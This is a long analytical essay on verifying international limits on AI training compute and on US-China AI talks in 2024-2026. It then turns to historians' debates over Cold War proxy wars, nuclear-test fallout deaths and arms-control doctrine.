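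Even some doubt is a problem, because governments seldom take a relaxed view of it. Panda and McKeon point out that American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States expanded its own missile force. By autumn 1961, satellite photographs indicated that the Soviets had perhaps two dozen long-range missiles at most. Verification can therefore be valuable even when nobody is cheating, because it stops a government from preparing for a threat that doesn't exist. The same may apply to a government that fears its rival is secretly close to superintelligence.

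### What there is to count

Charles Ferguson's view that AI verification is "nearly impossible" is much more convincing for some parts of AI than for others.

| Object | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales records, serial numbers | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Data centres | Buildings, power supply and heat, all visible from outside | What the computers are doing |
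| Training runs | Secure logs, and repeating a small part of the training | Runs on undeclared chips or just below the limit |
| Finished models | A digital fingerprint of the file, and test results | Copies, and behaviour that the tests did not provoke |
| Algorithms | Very little | A new method known to a few researchers |

Chips are the best place to start because large training runs need so many of them. A limit on training runs could be set at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the figure that California uses to define a frontier model. A powerful AI chip of the early 2020s performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach that limit. About 29,000 chips could reach it in 100 days, using some 40 megawatts of electricity, as much as the homes in a small city. A government that had hidden 3,000 chips would need more than two and a half years.

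These figures explain why Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic. He studied verification under three kinds of nuclear agreement and concluded that, if governments prepare properly, AI that depends on thousands of specialised chips need not be harder to monitor than the weapons that inspectors have coped with before.

The advantage shrinks as algorithms improve, however. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, after three years that ability takes an eighth as much, and the 3,000 hidden chips can produce it in four months. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same ability, and each reduction would bring more ordinary companies under inspection.

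Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests that countries could agree to share some information about a military model's weights (the numbers that make it up once trained), code, training data and logs. But none of this proves how a weapon will behave in battle, because software can be given different instructions within hours of passing a test, unlike a missile, whose behavior is more or less fixed.

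### Definitions, and work to do beforehand

Even a training run is hard to define. Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of text and then improve it through many further rounds of training, sometimes on material that other models wrote. A treaty would have to specify whether all of this is one run or several, and whether the computation used to produce that material counts. Otherwise, a company could stay below any limit by dividing its work into enough pieces.

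Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)." Nuclear negotiators spent years on them, and some of their solutions were artificial. New START, for example, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, because both sides found that easier than inspecting the weapons stored for it.

They also criticise AI researchers for confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA carries out inspections within a country to check whether its civilian programme is really civilian. Arms control treaties let rivals check each other's compliance with limits they have both accepted, either through intrusive visits, as under the INF Treaty, or from a distance. An agency that licensed and audited data centres would resemble the IAEA. A deal between the United States and China to limit the size of training runs would be arms control. An IAEA-style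 agency would not automatically give either government the evidence it wanted about the other.

Panda and McKeon advise doing the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. Cold War experience supports this. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but the treaty stalled for years, partly because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists bring their instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The treaty came into force in 1990, with new rules for verification. The scientists had needed political permission, and Mikhail Gorbachev was by then eager for agreements, but they already had working instruments when the politicians were ready to act. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange among verification experts for AI, which would cost very little compared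 with a data centre.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Neither had announced plans to hand that decision to a machine, so they gave up little by promising this. The statement didn't define control or include a way to verify compliance. A president who has six minutes to act on a computer's warning is in control in one sense, but might have little real choice.

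The official talks then lapsed for two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. In the view of Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, the visit moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks between the two countries.

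Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also announced the dialogue and the channel. It called the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not just AI that surpasses humans. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two sides would speed up work on military crisis communications.

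Before Trump and Xi met again, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped for a channel to report risks and an exchange on how to test large models, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television (2026). The two leaders met on November 19. The next day, Bessent announced a different agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

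This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is not clear exactly what the leaders agreed to. In the same interview, Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and later of a "major military operation." A rule about any decision would affect every drone that picks its own target, whereas a rule about major operations might require only that a general approve the start of a war. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for human control, but it mentions neither a military agreement nor the round of talks promised for November.

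Compliance would be hard to verify even with an agreed text. From the outside, an air strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that software launched alone. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day also may not be adding much judgement.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the September agreements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that give rivals a clearer view of each other and may prevent a crisis from escalating by accident. They are not arms control, because they do not restrain AI development, alter the balance of power or include any enforcement. Her standard is sensible, and by it the agreements are a reasonable beginning. The 1963 hotline was also only a confidence-building measure, and Washington and Moscow took nine more years to agree on missile limits.

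The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had similarly modest hopes before the May summit. It expected the two countries to remain fierce rivals, but considered military AI the easiest subject for talks because both want to avoid unintended escalation (CNAS, 2026). It thought talks could, at best, help leaders stop a slide into conflict.

The year's diplomacy supports one half of Niall Ferguson's prediction. China, which is behind, has been more willing than the United States to talk about joint controls, at least in public. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Xi asked for cooperation on safety, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation. Xi may also have wanted better access to American technology. He had said in Washington that the two countries should "draw on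 each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

The United States has not yet behaved as Ferguson hoped. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with that competition. Trump and Xi have so far discussed how to avoid an accident during the race, but have not addressed the race itself. They plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

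## The historians' case that the Cold War was violent and militarised

The hotline, the missile treaties and the rules for warships helped keep American and Soviet forces from fighting each other, but for decades both governments armed one side in other countries' wars or sent their own troops. Gaddis knew about these wars when he called the period a Long Peace, but many historians think the wars are central to the history of the Cold War. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XIII-31* (2012), Marilyn Young of New York University writes that most historians have long recognised that the Cold War was "more hot than cold".

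The Nation's *The Lethal Crescent* compares two blockades that began in 1948. Stalin closed the roads to the western sectors of Berlin, American and British aircraft flew in supplies, and after eleven months he reopened the roads without anyone firing a shot. In Manchuria, Mao Zedong's Communist army surrounded Changchun, which Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government still held. The siege lasted five months and killed between 120,000 and 200,000 people, many of whom starved or froze.

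The United States armed Chiang, and the Soviets helped Mao in Manchuria as they withdrew their troops, but neither superpower ordered the siege of Changchun. The Nationalists and Communists had been fighting on and off since 1927. Much of the disagreement about the Cold War's violence is over how much of it to blame on the superpowers and how much would have happened anyway.

### How local wars became part of a global one

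The Norwegian historian Odd Arne Westad used archives from Moscow to Pretoria to write *The Global Cold War* (2005). He argued that the conflict mattered most for what it did to the Third World, then the name for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. In a set of reviews also titled *The Global Cold War*, Combs, Hitchcock and colleagues (2007) explain and criticise his argument, and Westad replies.

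Westad thinks each superpower believed its model of modern life would suit everyone. The Americans offered markets and individual liberty, and the Soviets offered state planning and collective farms. Neither felt safe unless its model spread. Leaders of newly independent countries often wanted to modernise quickly, and many asked the superpowers for help. In a local dispute over land, or over who would succeed a colonial governor, one side could then end up with American backing and the other with Soviet backing.

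The New Republic's *Our Cold War World* traces this process to the assumption that any gain for one superpower, however remote, was a loss for the other. On that assumption, no country was too unimportant to fight over. Westad returned to the idea in *The Cold War: A World History* (2017). Hudson quotes his remark that events "in origin local and specific metamorphosed into manifestations for a global struggle."

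The United States intervened first, because it had the ships, aircraft and money. In the 1950s and 1960s it worked against governments in Iran, Guatemala, Cuba and the Congo, among others. The Soviet Union caught up in the 1970s, when it backed a brutal regime in Ethiopia and one side in Angola, and then invaded Afghanistan. Westad called the Cold War "a continuation of colonialism through slightly different means" and thought both powers had left several countries in almost permanent civil war.

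Fidel Castro's government thought that Khrushchev had capitulated in settling the Cuban missile crisis, and Westad considers this the main reason Cuba began to support revolutions abroad much more aggressively. In 1975 Castro sent troops to Angola, where three armed movements were competing for power as the Portuguese left. The Soviet Union armed the movement that Cuba supported, the United States funded the other two, and South Africa invaded to help them. The 1962 settlement made the United States and the Soviet Union safer without making every country safer, although many other decisions came between it and the war in Angola.

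The Russian historian Natalia Yegorova, one of the reviewers, objects that the Third World was always at the edge of the superpowers' rivalry. She also thinks that Westad overemphasises ideology, since Soviet leaders went into Africa partly to show that the Soviet Union was a real superpower. Westad replied that he was mainly describing the Cold War's role in the Third World, not the reverse. That narrower claim is enough to challenge the success story, because these wars were just as deadly even if they were marginal to the countries that supplied them. The New York Review of Books also points out that wars such as those in Angola and Vietnam often changed the course of the main conflict.

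### What the figure of twenty million includes

Westad writes about ideas and governments, whereas Paul Thomas Chamberlin focuses on deaths. McCallum explains in *The Book of the Dead* that Chamberlin relied on casualty estimates compiled at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo for *The Cold War's Killing Fields*. Those estimates determined what he covered. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 gets less than a page because it killed relatively few people, and the index has no entry for détente.

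This method reveals a belt of wars running from Lebanon through Iran, Afghanistan and South-East Asia to Korea. Seven out of ten people who died in violent conflicts between 1945 and 1990 died there, according to The Nation, along with 95 percent of the Soviet soldiers and nearly all the American soldiers killed in the Cold War. Chamberlin identifies three waves of killing:

- The Chinese civil war, the Korean War and the French war in Indochina made up the first, which peaked around 1950.
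- The second reached its height in the early 1970s and killed more than six million people. It included the American war in Vietnam, the massacre of Indonesian communists in 1965, Bangladesh's secession from Pakistan and the Khmer Rouge's rule in Cambodia.
- In the 1980s came Lebanon, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and the war between Iran and Iraq.

Chamberlin puts the total at more than twenty million dead. He compares this with My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers murdered about 400 civilians in 1968. Twenty million deaths over 45 years is about 1,200 a day, three times the number murdered at My Lai.

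Reviewers disagree about what the twenty million covers. The Nation describes them as deaths in conflicts related to the Cold War, and Heer (2025), in *Washington’s Dangerous China Consensus*, as deaths in proxy wars. McCallum takes the figure to cover the period's international conflicts and civil wars. McCallum's reading fits the figures better, because Hudson reports fourteen million deaths in the Asian belt, which is seven-tenths of twenty million, and the belt's share of *all* deaths in violent conflicts is also seven-tenths. The total therefore seems to include wars in which the superpowers played little part. Chamberlin (2015), in *The Cold War's Killing Fields*, a talk he gave three years before the book, put the toll of interventions, proxy wars and revolutions at about fifteen million. Twenty million is best treated as roughly the number of people who died in wars during the Cold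 War, rather than the number who died because of it.

McCallum also objects that counting deaths in absolute terms draws attention to populous countries. The Indonesian massacres killed perhaps 500,000 people out of 100 million, or 0.5 percent. Guatemala's civil war killed perhaps 200,000 out of six million, which is more than 3 percent, yet Guatemala barely figures in Chamberlin's book. A map of the Cold War based on the share of people killed would make Central America much more prominent.

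### How the Korean War grew

Totals can't show what the superpowers added to a war. Korea is a good case because Koreans had their own reasons to fight and the effects of outside help are unusually clear.

Korea had been a single country for centuries when Japan, its colonial ruler, surrendered in August 1945. American officers chose the 38th parallel to divide the Soviet and American occupation zones. Each power helped set up a government in its zone, and both governments claimed the whole country. Koreans were killing each other well before the war officially began. In 1948, a left-wing revolt on the southern island of Jeju and the government's response to it killed tens of thousands of people.

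Both Korean leaders wanted to unite the country by force. The United States refused to give Syngman Rhee, in the South, tanks or combat aircraft because it feared he would use them. Stalin also refused at first to support an invasion by Kim Il-sung, in the North, but changed his mind in early 1950, after Mao had won in China and American troops had left Korea. The Soviet Union supplied tanks and artillery, and its officers helped to plan the attack. Mao sent home tens of thousands of Korean soldiers who had fought in his army. The idea of invading was Kim's, but without this help he could hardly have captured Seoul in three days, as he did in June 1950.

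President Truman and his advisers saw the invasion of South Korea as a test by Moscow, and remembered how the democracies had given way to Hitler. They sent American troops, with United Nations approval. The same fear led them to put the US Navy between Mao and Taiwan and to increase aid for the French war in Indochina.

By the end of September American and South Korean forces had recaptured Seoul and driven the invaders out of most of the South. Truman could have stopped there, but his government tried to unite Korea under Rhee, and its army advanced towards the Chinese border. Mao, who feared an American army next to Manchuria, sent in hundreds of thousands of soldiers, who pushed it back.

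The front settled near the 38th parallel in the spring of 1951, and armistice talks began that July. The talks took two years, largely because the Americans would not force prisoners to return to China and North Korea. Stalin advised his allies not to hurry, since the war was tying down the United States. After he died in March 1953, the new Soviet leaders wanted a settlement, and the two sides signed an armistice in July.

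The Nation reports that more than three million people died in the Korean War, about a tenth of Korea's population. The United States dropped more tons of bombs on Korea than it had in the Pacific during the Second World War, and left 18 of the North's 22 largest cities and towns more than half destroyed. Koreans themselves did much of the killing. For example, the southern authorities executed more than 100,000 political prisoners as the North's army advanced.

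If the United States had stayed out of Korea, Kim Il-sung would probably have won in the summer of 1950. Far fewer people would have died, but the South would have come under one of the harshest dictatorships in the world. Many people would think, with good reason, that this was worth fighting to prevent. But that justifies only the first three months of the American war, not the march north, which brought in China, or the two years of fighting over a line that hardly moved.

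### Deaths from nuclear tests

The nuclear powers harmed people without fighting a nuclear war. Between 1945 and 1980 they carried out more than 500 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which scattered radioactive material around the world. *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen, Østern and colleagues, 2025), a study for the charity Norwegian People's Aid, estimates that these tests will eventually cause at least two million cancer deaths, about a quarter of which have already happened.

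The estimate of these deaths comes from multiplying a very small risk by a very large number of people, not from counting individual deaths. Scientists measure a population's total exposure in person-sieverts. If 1,000 people each receive a thousandth of a sievert, the total is one person-sievert. According to United Nations figures, atmospheric testing exposed the world to 5.44 million person-sieverts by 2000 and will expose it to about 30 million in all. *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing* puts the exposure from the Chernobyl accident at 600,000 person-sieverts, a fiftieth of the eventual total from testing.

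In 1991 a commission set up by an international physicians' group applied the best available estimate of cancer risk, which works out at about 7.9 deaths for every 100 person-sieverts:

5.44 million × 0.079 = 430,000 deaths by 2000

30.44 million × 0.079 = 2.4 million deaths in all

Later studies gave somewhat lower totals, and Casey-Maslen and colleagues put the total at about two million cancer deaths. Most of these deaths are still to come because carbon-14 takes 5,730 years to lose half its radioactivity. eNCA's *'They poisoned us'* gives a larger figure of at least four million premature deaths, which includes other diseases. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* projects about as many deaths from heart attacks and strokes as from cancer.

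The calculation assumes that even a tiny dose carries a proportionate risk. Averaged over five billion people, the exposure up to 2000 was about a thousandth of a sievert each, roughly what a patient gets from a low-dose CT scan. Casey-Maslen and colleagues cite large studies of nuclear workers and of children who had CT scans, which found no safe threshold. However, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, has warned against predicting deaths by adding up trivial doses across huge populations. The estimate also assumes that people thousands of years from now will still die of cancer at something like today's rates. The half million or so deaths that have probably already happened are a better figure to compare with the wars than two or four million.

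A US government study attributed about 11,000 deaths to fallout, according to the National Academies (2003). It covered only the United States, which has roughly a twentieth of the world's people. A twentieth of the global estimate of 430,000 is 21,500, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about two after adjusting for population.

Other researchers have looked for the harm in death records. *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality* found that people near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, were more likely to die of cancer the more radiation they had received. *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (Meyers 2019) compared fallout and deaths across American counties and found that the Nevada tests had caused substantial and lasting increases in mortality. Counties differ in many other ways, so this kind of study can wrongly attribute deaths to fallout, but it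 does not depend on assumptions about the distant future.

The people who lived closest to nuclear tests usually had no say in them. France tested in Algeria and Polynesia, Britain on Aboriginal land in Australia, and the United States in the Marshall Islands. Two of the 1,026 successful claims under France's 2010 compensation law came from Algerians.

Much of this harm was avoidable even during the rivalry. After the 1963 test ban treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested only underground, and they still developed new weapons and maintained deterrence. Some of the heaviest atmospheric testing took place in the two years before the treaty.

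### The cost of the arsenal

*Atomic Audit* (1998), which Stephen Schwartz edited for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calculated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars, more than a quarter of all its military spending. About 7 percent of the $5.5 trillion went on the bombs themselves, and far more went on the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carried them and the systems to command and defend them.

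The United States might not have saved this money if it hadn't built nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower relied on them in the 1950s partly because they were cheaper than matching the Soviet army in Europe. His reasoning explains why the country wanted a nuclear arsenal, but not why it had more than 31,000 warheads by 1967.

### The rivalry at home

Some Americans remember the Cold War as a time when a common enemy made their country better. Heer reports that Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who later helped shape President Biden's Asia policy, wrote in 2020 that a foreign competitor had often "pushed the United States to become its best self". In this view, fear of the Soviet Union led the government to fund highways, universities and the moon landing, and helped bring about civil rights.

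The historian Michael Brenes and the international relations scholar Van Jackson attack this memory in *The Rivalry Peril* (2025). Brenes is an insider, introduced in Kuo's *Proponents of the ‘New Cold War’ Misread the Dangers of the Old* as co-director of Yale's grand strategy programme, which Gaddis helped to found. Brenes and Jackson want to stop the United States from repeating the Cold War with China, and their account of the past serves that aim.

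The historians first argue that military spending was a poor substitute for social policy. In the podcast interview *‘The Rivalry Peril’ with Van Jackson and Michael Brenes* (McBrien, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), Jackson says that a million dollars spent on defence creates fewer jobs than the same sum spent on schools or hospitals, because weapons require more machinery and less labour. He adds that Cold War spending weakened the labour movement. Heer summarises the book's claim that the spending favoured highly educated white workers and made the country less equal.

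The point about jobs is persuasive, but the one about inequality is harder to reconcile with the dates. American incomes were more equal in the 1950s and 1960s, when defence took close to a tenth of national income, than in the 1980s, when it took about 6 percent. Defence spending may still have made the country less equal than it could have been, but that depends on what Congress would otherwise have done with the money. It might equally have built hospitals or cut taxes. Some of the civilian spending that people now admire, including a large student loan programme in 1958, got through Congress because its supporters called it defence.

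Brenes and Jackson have a stronger case about dissent. During the anti-communist campaigns associated with Senator Joseph McCarthy, thousands of teachers, officials and others lost their jobs because of their opinions or their friends. Most of them had no secrets to give away, though a search for spies was reasonable, since the Soviet Union did have spies in the United States and some had passed on the design of the atomic bomb. The rivalry made the suspicion last much longer, but it was not the only cause, as the United States had a similar panic in 1919 and 1920.

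Civil rights show both effects. Brenes accepts that competition with Moscow gave presidents a reason to act, because pictures of police dogs attacking Black protesters helped Soviet propaganda. He thinks this pressure influenced Eisenhower's decision to enforce desegregation at a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, and Kennedy's support for a civil rights law. Yet in October 1963 Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, let the FBI tap Martin Luther King's telephones because it suspected that one of King's advisers was a communist.

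The response to King also shows how limited the unity was. When he condemned the Vietnam War in 1967, *Life* magazine wrote that he had gone "beyond his personal right to dissent", according to The Nation. Americans were by then bitterly divided over the war. They had agreed more about the Soviet threat in the 1950s, but people were penalised for disagreeing, so it is hard to tell how much of that agreement was voluntary.

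### What would have happened without the rivalry

Defenders of the Cold War can reply that a third world war would have been far worse. The Second World War killed at least sixty million people in six years, or about 27,000 a day. That is more than twenty times the rate Chamberlin found for the Cold War. A nuclear war could have been worse still. Even a regional one might kill hundreds of millions through famine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Poison in our Communities*.

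This comparison can justify the smaller wars only if they helped prevent the larger one, and there is little sign that they did. The war in Angola did not make Berlin safer, and the Korean War led American officials to consider using atomic bombs. The stability–instability paradox suggests instead that nuclear deterrence made the smaller wars easier to start.

Defenders are right that many of these wars had local causes. McCallum notes that much of the same Asian belt was extremely violent in the mid-nineteenth century, when there were no superpowers. The Taiping Rebellion in China alone probably killed at least twenty million people, as many as all the wars Chamberlin covers. Commonweal makes a related complaint about Westad's later book, that labelling every postwar event "Cold War" makes those events harder to understand.

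The end of the rivalry provides a rough test of whether the superpowers were keeping wars going. Some wars did stop when the superpowers' help ended, and Namibia, El Salvador and Mozambique all reached peace between 1989 and 1992. The Nation says the killing fell considerably after 1991. But Angola's war, funded by oil and diamonds, continued until 2002, and in 1994 extremists in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people without any superpower contest. The evidence better fits the claim that the rivalry enlarged and prolonged many wars than the claim that it caused them. The added fighting may have killed millions of people in some of these wars.

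It is harder to say whether the United States should have let its opponents win. The historian Jerald Combs, one of Westad's reviewers, says that most historians now think Washington exaggerated the communist threat in the Third World, but he criticises Westad for not explaining what would have happened without American intervention. In his reply, Westad guessed that South Africa would have had majority rule sooner, Angola would have avoided its civil war, and Vietnam would have reunited earlier. He thought Vietnam's communists would have been even more doctrinaire had they won in 1965, and Angola would still have ended up corrupt, but many lives would have been saved.

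Deaths in war are only part of that calculation. The famine that Mao's policies caused between 1959 and 1961 killed at least fifteen million people, and perhaps more than twice as many, but China was officially at peace, so a count of war deaths leaves them out. Anyone who feared in 1965 that a communist victory might lead to something similar had a recent precedent.

But American policy did not reliably protect people from such regimes. The United States dropped three times as many tons of bombs on Cambodia as it had on Japan, and The Nation argues that this helped bring the Khmer Rouge to power. The Khmer Rouge then killed nearly a quarter of the population. Vietnam drove them out in 1979, but Washington saw Vietnam as a Soviet ally and supported letting the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. Resistance to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had a strong moral case,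 but Westad found that until early 1987 American pressure made it harder for Moscow to withdraw.

Westad's guesses also depend on what other countries would have done. Thomas Maddux, who edited the reviews, asks whether the Soviet Union, China and Cuba would have intervened less if the United States had done so. The archives can show that Soviet leaders often acted out of fear of American gains and that Castro sometimes acted without asking them, but not how either would have acted if the United States had not intervened.

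## The historians' case that stability doctrine served the arms race

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues in *Strange Stability* (2025) that the doctrine of stability helped to keep the arms race going. Strategists devised it to keep two nuclear arsenals from setting each other off, an achievement that even a reader who deplores the wars in Korea and Angola can admire. Wilson also argues that many of the scientists who promoted the doctrine were attached to the organisations that developed the weapons.

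Wilson describes the usual account in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*. In that account, the logic of nuclear weapons led inevitably to the idea of stability, and independent scientists used the idea to restrain what President Eisenhower called the military-industrial complex. Wilson thinks both halves are "wrong, or at least incomplete."

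### Where the ideas came from

In an extract from the book, Wilson (2025) traces the word "deterrence" to an English criminologist of the 1850s, who wanted a name for the effect of expected punishment on criminals. Lawyers later brought it into nuclear policy. Senator Brien McMahon, who had run the criminal division of the Justice Department, used it in Congress in 1951 while calling for thousands of atomic weapons. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state and another lawyer, compared nuclear retaliation to the punishment of burglars.

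Criminologists had never agreed that deterrence worked. Some doubted that criminals weighed costs and benefits at all, and those who believed in deterrence usually thought swift and certain punishment mattered more than severe punishment. Nuclear retaliation was as severe as a punishment can be, but it was far from certain to follow an attack on a place like West Berlin.

Stability was also a borrowed concept. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces Thomas Schelling's version to macroeconomics, where economists asked whether a shock to spending would fade or grow. The same reasoning applies to fear. Suppose each government responds to a rise in the other's alarm with a rise half as large. A scare of 10 points then leads to a response of 5, then 2.5, and the total levels off at 20. If each response is instead a tenth larger than the one before, 10 leads to 11, then 12.1, and the total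 keeps growing.

Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, understood stability differently from most strategists. CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, the summary of a talk by Wilson at Stanford, explains that Wiesner wanted to correct the arms race through continuous feedback, roughly as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. Governments would have had to keep watching the competition and adjusting it, whereas most strategists thought two well-protected arsenals were already stable and could stay as they were.

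Wilson also found that American strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability. Albert Wohlstetter's team at RAND, for example, had been studying how to protect bombers since the early 1950s. Francis Gavin's essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* notes that Wohlstetter stressed the survival of weapons from the start, while Schelling at first did not.

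This order of events undermines the claim that the theory produced the policy, though it doesn't discredit the theory, since engineers also built steam engines before physicists could explain them. If the Air Force and its advisers already wanted protected missiles, they would have welcomed a theory that justified building them, and nobody had much reason to ask what else might make the world stable.

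### An argument for every weapon

Wilson's more serious charge is that strategists used the idea of stability flexibly, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. People who weren't strategists noticed this at the time. In 1969 the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky observed that the two sides in the dispute over missile defence had swapped doctrines. Supporters of missile defence, most of whom had believed in nuclear deterrence, now led the attack on it. Opponents on the left had been sceptical of deterrence but became devoted to it (Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*).

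The calculations were also flexible. Wiesner, who opposed the missile shield, admitted in Time's *The ABM* that analysts lacked vital data about both the attacking missiles and the defence. He said analysts picked numbers that seemed rational, and "we use them to make whatever point serves our purpose."

The missiles that caused the last great crisis of the Cold War show how few weapons the criteria for stability could exclude. In talks during the 1970s, American negotiators had recommended weapons that were mobile and hard to destroy. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe, and could cite those talks as justification. NATO answered with the Pershing II, which was also mobile. Both missiles were stabilising by the usual technical tests, as the historian Susan Colbourn has pointed out, yet they frightened much of Europe.

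Stability also gave arms controllers a reason to reject disarmament. They argued that nobody could verify it, and that in a world without nuclear weapons the first country to rearm would have a huge advantage. Wilson remarks that this was very convenient for the research organisations they represented.

The argument about hidden weapons was also partly right. A bomb needs so little plutonium that a country which had made tons of it could probably have hidden enough for a dozen bombs. A hidden dozen would be decisive if everyone else had none, but would hardly matter if each side had kept 500. The argument is therefore strong against abolishing the last few hundred weapons and very weak against cutting arsenals of many thousands.

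### Development without deployment

Wilson calls the advisers "R&D elites" because, in his view, they always argued for more research and development. Many of them publicly opposed particular weapons, so people thought them independent. Wilson argues that this opposition fit a doctrine he calls "development without deployment", in which an adviser says a system is not ready, or not worth building now, but recommends continuing work on it.

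A government that follows this advice doesn't get the weapon, but its laboratories and consultants keep their funding. Deployment might even hurt them, since it fixes a design and moves money from research to manufacturing. An adviser could therefore sincerely fight the Pentagon over deployment without doing much harm to the institutions he worked for.

The distinction also limits Wilson's claim, because the advisers may have served military research without serving the whole military-industrial complex. A company that hoped to manufacture thousands of interceptors stood to lose a fortune if the advisers won. Arms controllers did not always protect research, either. Hans Bethe, the physicist at the centre of Wilson's best-known case, campaigned for a ban on nuclear tests, which would have made new warheads much harder to develop. The ABM Treaty, which many of the same people supported, prohibited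 testing as well as deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space.

Research that never leads to a weapon can drive an arms race. Peace Magazine's obituary *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* explains that the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile partly because they feared the other side would deploy missile defences. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty then kept those defences very small, but the extra warheads stayed.

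### The case of Bethe and Garwin

In 1967 the US government announced Sentinel, a network of nuclear-armed interceptors that would protect American cities against a small attack from China. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin criticised it in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Bethe, a Nobel laureate, had helped to build the first atomic bomb, and Garwin, who worked at IBM, had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb. They explained how an attacker could defeat such a system with decoys and other fairly simple measures.

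Many other people joined in. *Stopping Sentinel*, a 1974 chapter by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes how a researcher in Seattle wrote to newspapers and city officials to find out where the interceptors would go. At least seven of the first ten sites were very close to populated areas. Residents who had never thought about strategic stability did not want nuclear weapons in the suburbs, and President Nixon replaced Sentinel in 1969 with Safeguard, which would mainly defend missile silos.

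Bethe and Garwin became models of the scientist who speaks out. When Bethe died, Garwin and von Hippel (2005) remembered him in *In Memoriam* as "a citizen-advocate seeking to stem the arms race". Wilson thinks people wanted to believe in such figures because the Vietnam War had destroyed their trust in government and they found it consoling to imagine an insider keeping things under control.

Wilson tells the story of the article differently. J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology and society at Cornell, summarises Wilson's account in a blog post that shares the book's title (Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*). In this account, the two physicists, who had contracts with weapons makers at the time, submitted a draft that supported the weapon, and the magazine turned it into an attack through what Wilson calls "assertive hand-holding". Wilson relies on the physicists' correspondence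 with the magazine's editor, Dennis Flanagan, and on the records of government panels on which the physicists had served.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a version of this argument in January 2026. Four replies followed (listed in the *Bulletin*'s *Hans Bethe*), including one by von Hippel and one by Garwin's son Tom, who called Wilson's account "false and incoherent". The nuclear historian Barton Bernstein gave the most detailed criticism of the evidence in *Responsibility in scholarship* (2026).

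| Evidence | Wilson's reading | Bernstein's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the White House on the Nike-Zeus missile defence, 1960 | The advisers found "valid arguments" for it | They wrote that there "may be" valid arguments |
| A letter from Bethe, October 1960 | Bethe recommended spending $335 million | The letter is ambiguous and may endorse a cut of $63 million |
| A panel report on missile defence, October 1965 | The panel wanted design work and research to continue | The report warns early on that deployment might be a "net disadvantage" to the country |
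| The *Scientific American* article, 1968 | The editor reversed a favourable draft, and the authors accepted this to look like opponents while remaining insiders | The printed article still left room for a small system, and the motive is a guess |

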